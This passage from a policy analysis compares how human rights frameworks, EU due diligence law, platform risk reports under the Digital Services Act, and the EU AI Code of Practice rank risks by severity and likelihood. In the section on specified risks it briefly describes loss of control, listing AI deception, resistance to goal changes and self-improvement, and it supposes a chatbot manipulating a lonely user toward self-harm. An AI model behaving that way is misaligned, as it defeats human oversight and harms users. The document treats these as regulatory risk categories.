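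The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) adds duration and reversibility but leaves the method to each government. A government may even limit detailed assessment to categories of AI system it has defined in advance, so the convention is compatible with a hazard list as well as a severity test.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the treaty was not yet in force in October 2026. Twenty countries and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so model providers in Europe will still be subject to the Act's definition of risk.

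The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a voluntary method for assessing AI systems, uses four variables: scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scope includes both how many people are affected and how long the effects last. Assessors may combine the variables with a calculation, a matrix or a set of rules. The method can take account of grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many, so it covers both A and B, but it does not specify which should come first.

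HUDERIA begins with a triage, so that low-risk systems do not need the whole process. Assessors may stop there if the harms they find are "insignificant or unlikely". The "or" means that low likelihood alone could be enough to end the assessment. Assessors could therefore drop Risk A at this point, although it involves people dying.

An earlier confidential draft from the Council of Europe's secretariat, now on the website of the civil liberties group Statewatch, used only scale, scope and likelihood in the first calculation and left out reversibility. Without reversibility, A, B and C each have a summed severity of 7, so likelihood alone would put B first. The published version includes reversibility from the start, which moves risks of irreversible harm up the ranking.

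### The EU's due diligence directive

EU law already contains a duty under which severity and likelihood determine where a company must look more closely, although legislators did not write it for AI models. The duty is in *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the corporate sustainability due diligence directive (CSDDD), which legislators amended in April 2025 and February 2026.

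Under Article 8, a company first uses reasonably available information to find the general areas of its business where harms are most likely and most severe. It must then carry out an in-depth assessment of those areas. Under Article 9, a company that cannot fully address every harm at the same time must prioritise them by severity and likelihood. Once it has addressed the worst harms within a reasonable time, it must move on to lesser ones.

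The definition of severity follows the Guiding Principles closely. It joins scale, scope and irremediable character with "or", and irremediability depends on whether the company could restore people to an equivalent situation "within a reasonable period of time". A remedy that takes ten years would therefore not make a harm much less severe.

The directive does not state whether severity or likelihood comes first. Shift's *CSDDD Explainer* (2026) describes likelihood as one of two factors for ranking potential harms. Frank Bold argues that severity should come first because the directive builds on the UN and OECD standards. This is reasonable, but a company could reply that legislators knew those standards and chose not to write that order into Article 9. Article 8 is even harder to apply to rare disasters, because if "most likely" and "most severe" are both conditions, an area with a small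 chance of a catastrophe might never get an in-depth assessment.

Whether a company multiplies could affect penalties. A new paragraph in Article 9 protects a company that prioritised correctly from penalties merely for leaving a less significant harm unaddressed. Frank Bold warns that a company that prioritised wrongly can face significant penalties. Two firms that scored A, B and C identically could therefore be in different legal positions because only one of them multiplied.

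The amended Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is likely to affect few AI providers soon. Most of the national rules will apply from 26 July 2029, according to the EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026). They will cover EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and non-EU companies with over €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. A small laboratory with a very capable model could fall outside both groups.

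The directive also covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product on the company's behalf after a sale. That makes sense for shoes or batteries, but most of the harm from an AI model comes from its use. A provider that runs the model on its own servers might still be responsible for some of that harm as part of its own operations, but the text is unclear on this.

### When nobody knows the likelihood

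Likelihood is often the factor a provider knows least about when it releases a model. If no earlier model had a certain ability, there is no record of how often people misuse it. Likelihood also depends on decisions other companies have yet to make, such as which products to build on the model and which safeguards to add. Both of the OECD's examples of likelihood rely on experience with systems already in use.

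A provider that scores likelihood as 1 because it finds no past incidents treats a lack of information as evidence of safety. HUDERIA's advice does not fully prevent this mistake, because it generally bases probability on the kind, quantity and quality of information indicating that a risk is likely to materialise, and little such information exists for a new risk. A score of 3 is just as much a guess, though it looks more neutral. Scoring every unknown risk as 5 would fill the top of the list with speculation.

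The effect of an unknown likelihood depends on the ranking method. Suppose nobody knows the likelihood of risk A. If the provider multiplies summed severity by likelihood, A could score anything from 12 to 60. It would rank last with a likelihood of 1 or 2, tie with C at 3, and rank first at 4 or 5. If the provider ranks by severity first, A ties with C on severity and stays ahead of B whatever its likelihood, so only the order of A and C is uncertain. The severity-first method therefore works better when estimates of likelihood are poor, as they often are for new models.

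Using likelihood to decide whether a risk needs a full assessment is also circular. Under the Code, providers estimate probability only after they have tested the model, so a provider that skipped testing because of a low estimate would be guessing the test results. Likelihood should therefore count for less in deciding which risks must be assessed than in deciding which harms to fix first.

A test for which risks must be assessed cannot ignore likelihood entirely, because people can imagine a route from almost any model to somebody's death. One possible minimum is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable provider could see a credible path from the model to the harm. The OECD's table places foreseeability alongside likelihood, and the EU directive uses a similar condition for harms to some of the rights it covers. Risk A might meet this minimum because patients already ask chatbots about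 their medicines and a quick trial found a dangerous error about the disease. In the full assessment, the provider could then work out how often such errors occur and how many patients would act on them.

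## How companies have chosen their priorities

A company could choose a ranking method that keeps an awkward risk off the top of its list. It is hard to tell whether companies do this, because a published assessment may describe the rating scales but leave out the grade each risk received. Companies that endorse the Guiding Principles accept that the most severe harms to people should be addressed first, but in practice they might start with the risks that threaten their reputation, expose them to lawsuits or are easiest to fix.

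### The Lantern assessment

Lantern is a programme through which technology companies warn each other about the sexual exploitation of children online. A company that finds abuse images or a suspected offender can upload a "signal", such as an email address, a web link or the digital fingerprint of an image. Other companies can then search their own services for it. If a signal is wrong, an innocent person could lose accounts on several platforms at once or be arrested.

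The Tech Coalition, the industry alliance that runs Lantern, commissioned a study of these side effects from BSR, a non-profit organisation that works with companies. The resulting report, *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023), covers work done between April and August 2023. BSR started from the rights in the main international treaties and consulted child protection groups, digital rights groups and participating companies. It then narrowed the possible risks to eight categories that crossed "a threshold of relevance for the Tech Coalition", including privacy, freedom of expression and bodily security. BSR does not define this threshold or list the risks that fell below it, so readers cannot check how it made the choice that matters most for a rule about which risks companies must assess.

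BSR states that it ranked risks to people and not risks to the business. It used four scales with five grades each, summarised here.

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Smallest range of users | Limited range | Majority | Larger majority | All or a significant number of users, or much of a specific group |
| **Scale** | Harm to body, mind or livelihood unlikely | Indirect or moderate harm possible | Direct, lasting or major harm likely | Death or irreversible loss possible | Death or irreversible loss certain |
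| **Remediability** | Remedy will restore the person | Likely to | May help to | Rarely can | Will not |
| **Likelihood** | Highly unlikely | Some minor risk | More probable than not | High | Certain or already happening |

BSR defines scope as the number of people affected but mostly grades it by the share of users. Read literally, its scale gives a harm to 40 million of a service's 100 million users a "limited" scope, because they are not a majority. Kernell and Veiberg's scale, by contrast, gives its top grade to a harm that reaches more than 20% of an area's population.

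The two highest grades for scale describe the same outcomes and differ only in how certain those outcomes are. Likelihood therefore counts twice, once on its own and once inside scale, and a risk that might kill people can never get the top grade for gravity. Censorship that left people's health and income intact would get a low grade, a weakness shared with Kernell and Veiberg's scale. A 30% chance has no obvious place on the likelihood scale, since the grades jump from "some minor risk" to "more probable than not".

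BSR's findings chapter describes four ways Lantern could harm people and discusses severity and likelihood in words. BSR does not publish a grade for each risk or a formula for combining the grades.

| Route to harm | Scope | Scale | Remediability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and sharing data | Large | Least to most serious | Perhaps none once data is out | May exceed that of a company acting alone |
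| Acting on signals | Large | Serious to life-threatening | Possible for a lost account, none for an arrest | May exceed that of a company acting alone |
| Government involvement | Large | Serious to life-threatening | Full to none | May exceed that of a company acting alone |
| Unintended effects on children | Small | More serious, because children are vulnerable | Less likely | May be likely, and varies by platform |

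No route ranks as the most severe. Three of them have the same scope and overlapping grades for scale, and "least to most serious" covers every grade. For those three, BSR also compares the likelihood of harm with that of a single company's own child protection work instead of using its five grades. The effects on children would rank last if scope decided the order and might rank first if scale did, but BSR never has to choose between the two. Its clearest judgement about severity is that the abuse Lantern exists to fight is one of the most severe harms associated with technology companies.

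The ranges are wide because each route covers very different harms. "Acting on signals" includes both removing a harmless post and wrongfully detaining its author. If BSR had graded them separately, the detention would clearly have ranked higher on scale and irremediability, and the client would have known which to work on first.

BSR worked through one hard decision in detail, which was whether companies should share data about minors. It asked whether limiting a right would serve a legitimate aim, whether the limit was necessary and proportionate, and whether it would discriminate. It did not use the severity scales. BSR advised against sharing such data unless evidence showed that companies needed it to detect abuse. This supported the Tech Coalition's existing decision to exclude information about children and teenagers, apart from the fingerprints of abuse images.

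The study ends with 19 recommendations. BSR did not tie them to individual risks because one measure may address several. In its published response, the Tech Coalition reported that it had implemented nine and was "pursuing or investigating" the other ten. Investigating a recommendation is a weak commitment, but the Coalition did not openly reject any, so its response does not show which risks it would have addressed last.

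BSR acknowledges that its criteria are "reliant on professional judgment, rather than precise calculations". This is more honest than giving a score to two decimal places, because arithmetic can easily distort a ranking. But readers can trust professional judgment more easily when they can see each grade and the reason for it.

The client was also the subject of the study. This gave BSR access to the participating companies, and it did report some unflattering findings, including that some participants might act on signals automatically without checking them. However, a consultancy that relies on industry commissions has a reason to avoid findings that would stop a launch, and BSR says its conclusions are not an audit. Nothing in the report suggests that payment changed a rating, but an outsider could not tell without the individual ratings.

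### Severity for a sector, and severity for a product

BSR's *Human Rights Assessment of the Software-as-a-Service Sector* covers software that businesses rent over the internet. It considers scope, scale and remediability for the sector as a whole rather than for individual products or companies. This approach is cheaper than separate studies, and a small firm can use the results to identify which rights to think about. However, if a firm sells both payroll software and case-management software for the police, the assessment does not show which of the two needs more scrutiny.

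A general-purpose AI model creates the same difficulty within a single product, because customers could build both the payroll tool and the police tool on it. Averaging across the model's uses would hide the difference between the two tools. The provider could not assess every use, so it would have to take the rough first look that a severity test requires and then pick some uses to study.

BSR's usual method also weighs factors other than severity. According to BSR's *Human Rights Assessments*, the list of risks a company should act on depends on how salient each risk is and on "current management", meaning how well the company already controls it. The method considers leverage too, which is the company's ability to change the harmful practices of others. A severe risk the company manages well can therefore rank below a milder one it has neglected.

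This makes sense for deciding how to spend a budget. It would work badly as a test of which risks to assess, because the company would have to assume that its safeguards worked before studying whether they did. A provider might decide, for instance, that its filter had dealt with sexual images made without consent, give the risk a low priority and never test whether people could get around the filter.

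### What the benchmarks measure

The broadest evidence on company practice comes from the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit organisation that scores large companies on their social and environmental record. It released its latest results in January 2026. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Kick-starting 2026 Global Webinar* (2026) gives figures for how 2,000 of the world's most influential companies handle human rights risks in their supply chains:

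- 338 companies (17%) identify the risks.
- 202 (10%) identify and assess them.
- 130 (6.5%) identify, assess and act on them.

Most companies therefore don't get far enough for the choice of ranking method to matter. Consultation is also rare. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Social Benchmark* reports that 13% of the 2,000 companies involve stakeholders in identifying or assessing human rights risks, and 4% involve them in deciding how to respond.

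These figures show what companies disclose, which may be less than what they do. The Alliance counts only public disclosures in English. The supply chain figures also leave out harm that a company's products do to users and bystanders, which is the main concern with AI models.

The World Benchmarking Alliance examines a smaller group more closely in its *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark*, which scores about 100 companies in food, clothing, mining and energy, electronics manufacturing and car making. In earlier rounds, its researchers drafted each assessment from company disclosures, then let the company comment and send more evidence before they settled the score (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2024).

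In the latest round of the World Benchmarking Alliance's benchmark, 80% of the companies improved. The benchmark page lists the other 20% as regressing or stagnating, while a summary of the Alliance's *2026 Benchmark Hub* (2026) puts the share that regressed at nearly one in four. Boards at 75% of the companies now review human rights strategy, up from 47% in the previous round, but only 10% of companies assess how their human rights risks relate to their business model and strategy.

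That last figure comes closest to showing what guides companies' priorities. A clothing brand may list low pay in its suppliers' factories as a risk without asking whether the low prices it pays and the short deadlines it sets are the cause. Similarly, 87% of the companies write human rights into their supplier contracts, but only 39% commit to responsible purchasing practices. Companies seem more willing to place duties on others than to change how they make money. A preference for what is easiest to act on would explain this pattern, but a contract clause is also quicker to introduce than a new purchasing policy, and some companies may adopt such a policy later.

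Average scores for human rights due diligence in the same benchmark also differ by company location. Cole (2026), in *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us*, reports that US companies averaged 34.1 out of 100, while companies from the UK, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Germany and France averaged 51.8. A specialist at the Alliance told Cole that European companies were updating their methods to meet stakeholders' expectations and possibly stricter rules. Law is a plausible cause of the gap, but the comparison does not separate its effect from those of industry or public pressure.

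Neither benchmark records whether a company put its most severe risk first. The oil and gas company Eni scored 100 out of 100 for due diligence, which is good evidence that it has a documented process but much weaker evidence that it chose the right risks.

### What AI developers publish

Less has been published about AI. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* examines what 200 large technology companies disclose. Of these, 77 publish ethical principles for AI, and 41 include respect for human rights in those principles. Only 24 explain how they govern AI internally. None of the 200 showed that it had carried out a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of the AI systems it develops, buys or uses.

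The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (July 2026) repeated the last finding. Companies may still be assessing these risks, and some say they are, but they rarely disclose which systems they covered, whom those systems might affect or what they found. The sample also extends well beyond AI developers, to chip makers, telecoms operators and companies such as Spotify and Uber.

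The Alliance considers that only one assessment comes close to its standard, a study Microsoft commissioned of technologies it licenses to law enforcement agencies. That study covers only one kind of customer and does not rank every risk of a general-purpose model. It is probably the assessment that the campaign group Open MIC, which had followed it closely, criticised. Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* describes a study of Microsoft's cloud services for businesses and its AI technologies. The assessors looked for possible harms, considered whether Microsoft caused them, contributed to them or was only linked to them, and recommended responses. Microsoft had promised the report by late 2022 and released it in June 2023.

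Meta has a corporate human rights policy and publishes an annual human rights report, now in at least its third edition. Facebook's 2025 risk assessment under EU law refers to both. But according to ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), the assessment does not summarise the results of Meta's wider human rights work or explain how they influenced it. Readers therefore cannot tell from the assessment which risks that work put first.

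The Alliance's summary does not discuss OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral AI, so it is better evidence about large technology groups than about specialist AI laboratories, which are better known for catastrophic risk frameworks that start from named dangers. For large technology groups, at least, there is too little public information to check whether a developer ranked the harms of its models by severity to people. A developer might have done so carefully in private, but a regulator could not rely on that.

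### Fixed categories under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), large online platforms and search engines are not entirely free to choose which risks they assess. Article 34 requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess certain categories of risk every year. These include illegal content, threats to elections and public debate, harm to minors and wellbeing, and "any actual or foreseeable negative effects for the exercise of fundamental rights".

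A platform must include fundamental rights in its assessment. This requirement is stricter than the EU's Code for AI models, which lets a provider conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk. But fundamental rights include every right in the EU Charter, from free expression to data protection, and the platform decides how closely to examine each one.

According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024), 19 of the 25 designated services published the first assessments between 22 November and 4 December 2024. ECNL, a civil society organisation in The Hague, later reviewed three rounds of reports, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, focusing on fundamental rights.

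Most of the first reports had no separate section on these rights. By the third round, all except YouTube's had one, so the legal category had an effect. But ECNL found little improvement in the content. None of the reports covered the full range of Charter rights.

The reports also give little sign of how the platforms ranked the rights they did cover. TikTok gave fundamental rights as a whole a "medium" rating for residual risk, the risk left after its safeguards. It named five rights as the most relevant but did not explain how it chose them or how severe the harm to each might be. A single rating could combine a grave risk to privacy with a slight risk to another right. X described risk as a function of probability and severity and sorted its risks into three tiers, but gave no thresholds for the tiers.

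ECNL's sharpest criticism is that no platform had meaningfully assessed its own effects on privacy and data protection, even though these companies collect vast amounts of personal data for advertising and recommendations. YouTube mainly considered whether outsiders could access the data and paid little attention to its own profiling of users. The companies may have avoided studying practices that earn them money, or they may have already assessed privacy under the GDPR and seen no reason to repeat the work. ECNL argues that in the second case they should have included the relevant findings.

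The companies already had some of the missing evidence. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation decisions and reversed 247,357 of them, or 51%. TikTok restored about 1.3 million items after more than 3 million complaints, or 43%. ECNL treats these as error rates for the decisions people appealed. They are a poor measure of moderation overall, because users mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. But the figures are direct evidence of how many people had lawful or permitted posts taken down, which is part of the scope of the harm to free expression. Neither company examined them seriously in its risk assessment.

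#### The neglect of platform design

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) covers Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. It criticizes the platforms for concentrating on harmful posts and badly behaved users and writing much less about their own design features, such as videos that play automatically and recommender systems, the software that decides what each person sees next.

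The difference affects what a company does about a harm. X acknowledged in its report that heavy use of social media may increase the risk of depression and self-harm. In response, it cited a ban on posts that encourage suicide or self-harm, but that ban does nothing to reduce heavy use. Facebook used the phrase "problematic use" once in its 95-page report, as background to a safeguard rather than as a risk. TikTok offered tools to limit screen time but did not examine whether its own design encouraged heavy use.

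YouTube did better, naming the risk that its service could stimulate behavioural addiction in children and listing break reminders and switching off autoplay on supervised accounts as safeguards. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a university research centre, notes that YouTube did not say whether its time management tools reduce that risk. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group also cites a simulation of a 13-year-old in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders on YouTube for the first time. One in three of the videos YouTube then recommended contained harmful material on eating disorders.

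Companies may have neglected design because changing it would reduce viewing time and advertising revenue. Another possible explanation is that they already had moderation teams, policies and counts of removed posts, so risks from content were the easiest to write about. The Coordination Group thinks the companies probably relied heavily on existing material for their first reports, which would fit the second explanation, although it does not make this argument about design. Under either explanation, the companies were not choosing risks by severity. A risk that reaches every user through the recommender system has a very large scope, so companies that followed the three tests would have given it close attention.

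More practice has not clearly solved the problem. Arning writes in *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'* that the November 2025 reports show no relevant progress over earlier ones. The conclusion comes from a comparison by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, which examined, among other things, whether platforms treat risks as structural or only as misuse by others. ECNL is slightly more positive about the reports' structure, but not about their substance.

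These reviewers are all outside critics who could read only what the platforms published. The platforms may have better analysis that they have not released. Regulators can ask for it, but their first overview mostly compiled what companies and civil society had reported. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes that the overview repeatedly mentions concerns about recommender systems. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the European Board for Digital Services, the group of national regulators which produced the overview, now needs to examine the platforms' assessments critically and draw on independent research.

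This experience suggests that an AI provider required to report on a category of risk could do so without studying the worst harm in that category. A duty to "assess fundamental rights", for example, would let a provider write ten pages on offensive language and one paragraph on surveillance. Requiring providers to grade severity for each right separately would partly solve this problem, provided that they also had to publish their grades and evidence.

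### The case for letting companies choose

Two good arguments for letting companies set their own priorities are that they know their operations better than a regulator does and that they can't study everything in depth.

NomoGaia's *Human Rights Risk Assessment*, a method for companies preparing for the EU's due diligence directive, uses the concerns a company already has to help set the scope. NomoGaia advises assessors to interview managers early, because operations managers often know which inefficiencies are causing trouble, and safety teams keep the injury records. It also warns that an excessively broad scope dilutes the work. The main human rights texts contain more than 40 rights, while fieldwork at a factory or mine usually lasts three to five days and reaches about 60 people on average.

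But it also warns that too narrow a scope creates tunnel vision, and it does not let companies pick only the risks they like. An outside consultant usually does the assessment, and the scope can change if the investigation finds something unexpected. The assessment is meant partly to find risks that nobody in the company has ever been assigned to look for. In separate guidance, NomoGaia insists that companies prioritize impacts by the severity of the potential harm, not by how easy they are to address.

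The argument from knowledge depends on companies using what they know. YouTube and TikTok knew how often they reversed their own decisions but did little with the figures. AI providers also have gaps in their knowledge, because they often cannot see what happens inside their customers' products.

Limited resources are a stronger argument, at least for small companies. BSR's study of Lantern took about five months and covered one programme. A small AI developer could not repeat that for each new model, and even a large developer might struggle. This supports a short first look at many risks, followed by a full study of a few. It does not justify letting the company alone choose the few, or letting the largest companies in the world leave their main source of revenue out of the first look.

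The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework lets a company choose its salient issues but makes that choice easier to challenge. A reviewer compares the company's list with the issues one would expect from its sector, business model and recent problems. If an expected issue is missing, the company needs a reasonable explanation. TikTok's list of five rights would have trouble passing this check because TikTok did not explain why it chose those five.

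## Systemic risk and the four risks the EU Code requires

An AI provider that has signed the Code can justify leaving most risks to people's rights out of its full assessment by saying they are not "systemic". How easily it can do so depends on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and the Code's procedure for applying it.

### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the Act, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes in full, defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model's provider through the companies that build on the model to the people who use their products.

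#### Specific to high-impact capabilities

Under Article 3(64), a capability is high-impact if it matches or exceeds those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. An ability that only one model had in 2024 may be common two years later, even in small models that anyone can download. The harm to a victim is the same, but a provider can then argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

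Lawyers could read "specific to" strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, a risk counts only if it exists because of the most advanced capabilities. On the loose reading, it also counts if weaker models pose some of the risk and the most advanced models make it much worse.

The experts who chaired the drafting favour the strict reading. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call specificity the core component of the definition. They also urge the Commission to announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". CDT objects that after a model has qualified as one with systemic risk, each of its risks must then qualify separately. CDT also points out that the Act treats systemic risks as growing with a model's reach as well as with its capabilities, which fits the loose reading better.

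Small image generators can already produce sexual images of people without their consent, so on the strict reading this risk probably does not qualify. On the loose reading, the provider would have to ask whether its new model makes such images more convincing, or lets someone with no technical skill make them from a single photograph.

Discrimination may still pass this test, even though weak models are often biased. CDT cites research on African American English in which larger language models understood the dialect better but could still be more prejudiced against it. Size isn't the same as capability, and this is only one kind of bias, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that bias fades as models improve.

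#### Significant impact on the Union market

"The Union market" is a strange measure of harm to people, but it makes more sense in a law whose purposes include improving the EU's internal market as well as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the definition, a risk can affect that market either through the models' reach or through actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's fundamental rights, to health, safety or security, or to society at large.

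Harm to rights therefore counts, but in the Act's wording it counts as a cause of market impact. A literal reader could accept that a translation model gravely harmed the thirty asylum seekers whose statements it got wrong, and still deny any significant impact on the EU market. A more generous reader would reply that the law protects rights within that market, so a serious effect on rights is itself the impact. The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, but a provider that preferred the first could cite the wording in support.

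The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" prevents a provider from dismissing a risk merely because nobody has been hurt yet, which helps people at risk from new models.

#### Spread along the value chain

This condition probably excludes very little, because the risk only has to be capable of spreading, and most faults in a general-purpose model can spread to the products built on it. "At scale" has its everyday meaning here, reaching many products or people, and does not refer to how gravely the model harms each person.

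#### What recital 110 adds

A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law. It guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. The excerpt from *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* on ai-act-law.eu lists dangers that international approaches have identified, including deliberate misuse, loss of control, help with biological and other weapons, and cyber-attacks.

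The list on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page also includes risks to rights, such as disinformation, harm to privacy, and "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". Legislators put discrimination in the same list as weapons, so it is hard to argue that it can never be systemic. The mention of individuals also suggests that they were not thinking only of damage to whole societies. The recital identifies subjects that need attention, but it does not make every biased model a systemic risk.

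### How a provider identifies systemic risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code turns the definition into a procedure with three steps.

1. **Compile a list.** The provider lists risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It works from five types, which repeat the wording of Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It takes into account incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office and its scientific panel.
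2. **Analyse each risk.** The provider looks at the nature of the risk, using a set of "essential" and "contributing" characteristics, and at its sources.
3. **Decide.** On the basis of that analysis, the provider identifies which risks are systemic.

It then adds the four specified risks, whatever the three steps produced.

At the first step, the provider must draw upon the examples in Appendix 1.1. Besides non-discrimination and intimate images, these include freedom of expression, privacy, public mental health, democratic processes, the environment, animal welfare, economic security and the concentration of power. A signatory would therefore breach its commitment if it never considered privacy, although it may consider the risk and conclude in good faith that it is not systemic.

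The appendix on sources lists 14 capabilities, 10 "propensities" and 13 other factors. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. A propensity is a tendency in how a model behaves, and the Code's examples include discriminatory bias and disregard for fundamental rights. The other factors include the number of people who use the model. The final text added a capability missing from the earlier drafts, the ability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

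Rights appear in the Code both as things a model might harm and as part of the explanation of how harm arises, so they can enter an assessment indirectly. For example, a provider that decides discrimination is not a systemic risk may still have to study its model's bias if that bias could help someone manipulate voters from a particular minority.

#### Hiring bias in the procedure

Suppose a provider's tests suggest that its model gives lower marks to job applicants with foreign-sounding names. Non-discrimination is one of the Code's examples, so the provider has to consider this risk at the first step.

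At the second step, the model's use in dozens of recruitment tools makes spread easy to establish and a significant impact plausible. Specificity is harder to establish. The company might find the same bias in its older and smaller models, conclude that the risk does not depend on advanced capabilities, and stop there. Another company with identical results might reason that the risk does depend on advanced capabilities, because employers trust only the most capable models to screen applicants without supervision. It would then have to carry out the full assessment.

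Both companies could be acting in good faith. Neither would have asked how much a rejected applicant loses.

Signatories to the Code recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and accept that they should consider trends in adoption and development when they identify risks. A company whose model was spreading quickly through recruitment software would therefore have to consider more than the tools that use it today. But the principle addresses missing evidence, so it does not resolve the disagreement between these two companies about what "specific" means.

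### The four specified risks

The specified risks in Appendix 1.4 are broader than their short names suggest.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for someone to design, obtain or release a weapon, or by making the weapon much more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, resistance to changes in its goals, and a model that improves itself or builds other AI systems.
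- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical systems such as power grids. It might do so by finding vulnerabilities automatically or by running many attacks at once.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could enable someone to distort what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised messages aimed at large populations or at decision-makers with a lot at stake.

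Three of these descriptions refer to an increase in what the model makes possible. The provider has to find out what an attacker could do with the model that was previously impossible or much harder. That question suits weapons and hacking, where an expert can compare people working with and without the model.

Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four to a human rights risk, and its description mentions fundamental rights and exploitation based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or disability. But it mostly concerns the manipulation of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. If a chatbot gradually persuades one lonely user to harm himself, the manipulation doesn't target a large population, and the user probably isn't a high-stakes decision-maker. The provider would have to consider the case under public mental health, which the Code gives only as an example,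 and then decide whether the risk was systemic.

### What changes when a risk is specified

The main effect is that the provider cannot argue at the third step that a specified risk lacks an essential characteristic, because the drafters have already decided that question for every signatory.

To decide whether each identified risk is acceptable, the company must generally also define "systemic risk tiers" for it under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's final text. Tiers are levels of danger that the company sets in advance, based partly or wholly on what the model can do. They must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached.

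The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives an example of an unacceptable risk tier for cyber offence. A model reaches the tier if it can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. The example is meant only to show how a tier is structured, but a tier defined this way also lets testers check whether a model has reached it and prevents the company from changing the threshold unnoticed after seeing the results.

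For a risk that is not specified, the company may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Discrimination would be a strong candidate for this exception because the final Code requires companies to define tiers in terms of capabilities, and bias is a propensity. A company can measure how differently its model marks identical CVs under different names, but a wide gap in marks is not a capability. The March draft, by contrast, let companies define tiers by propensities, harmful outcomes or expected harm alone.

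The exception also affects forecasts. A signatory must estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, but only for risks that have tiers. The AI Office would therefore receive a forecast for cyber-attacks but might not receive one for discrimination, even from a company that had identified discrimination as a systemic risk.

Most other requirements are the same for every risk that the provider identifies as systemic, so the large difference is between those risks and the ones that never enter the process.

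#### Severity comes late

Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but only for risks it has already identified. No earlier step includes a formal estimate of severity, so the provider has to judge whether an impact is "significant" before assessing how severe the harm would be. Using likelihood to screen risks is circular in the same way.

The estimate, when it is made, may take a form that doesn't suit harm to people. One of the Code's examples is a range of damage in euros. Euros are a reasonable unit for a power cut, but if a model exposed a journalist's sources, an estimate in euros would capture the journalist's lost earnings and miss most of the harm.

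#### After someone has been hurt

The Code treats harm to one person differently once it has happened. Under Commitment 9, a signatory must report a serious incident to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline runs from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
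| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A single death is enough to require a report, whether or not the company had identified the risk as systemic. If a company's chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself and he died, the company would have to report the death even if it had screened out mental health risks a month earlier. The incident would then count as relevant information the next time the company compiled its list of risks.

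A risk can return to the process in this way, but only after somebody has suffered the harm. The order of the deadlines also has little to do with how badly people are harmed, since a cybersecurity breach that injured nobody has a shorter deadline than a death. This is probably because breaches spread quickly and others may still be able to stop them.

### The Code's criteria beside the severity tests

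Appendix 1.2 lists nine characteristics of systemic risks. Some resemble the tests of scale, scope and irremediability, but the resemblance is rarely close.

| Characteristic in the Code | Status | Closest severity test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | None | Concerns where the risk comes from |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Essential | Scale and scope, loosely | Measures the market, not the person |
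| Impact can spread at scale along the value chain | Essential | Scope, in part | Can be met before anyone knows how many people the model would harm |
| Increases with capabilities | Contributing | None | Concerns future models |
| Increases with reach | Contributing | Scope | People reached may not be people harmed |
| High velocity | Contributing | Irremediability, in part | Speed leaves less time to prevent lasting harm |
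| Compounding or cascading | Contributing | Scope, in part | Concerns chains of events and other systemic risks |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing | Irremediability | Concerns lasting changes, not the victim's position |
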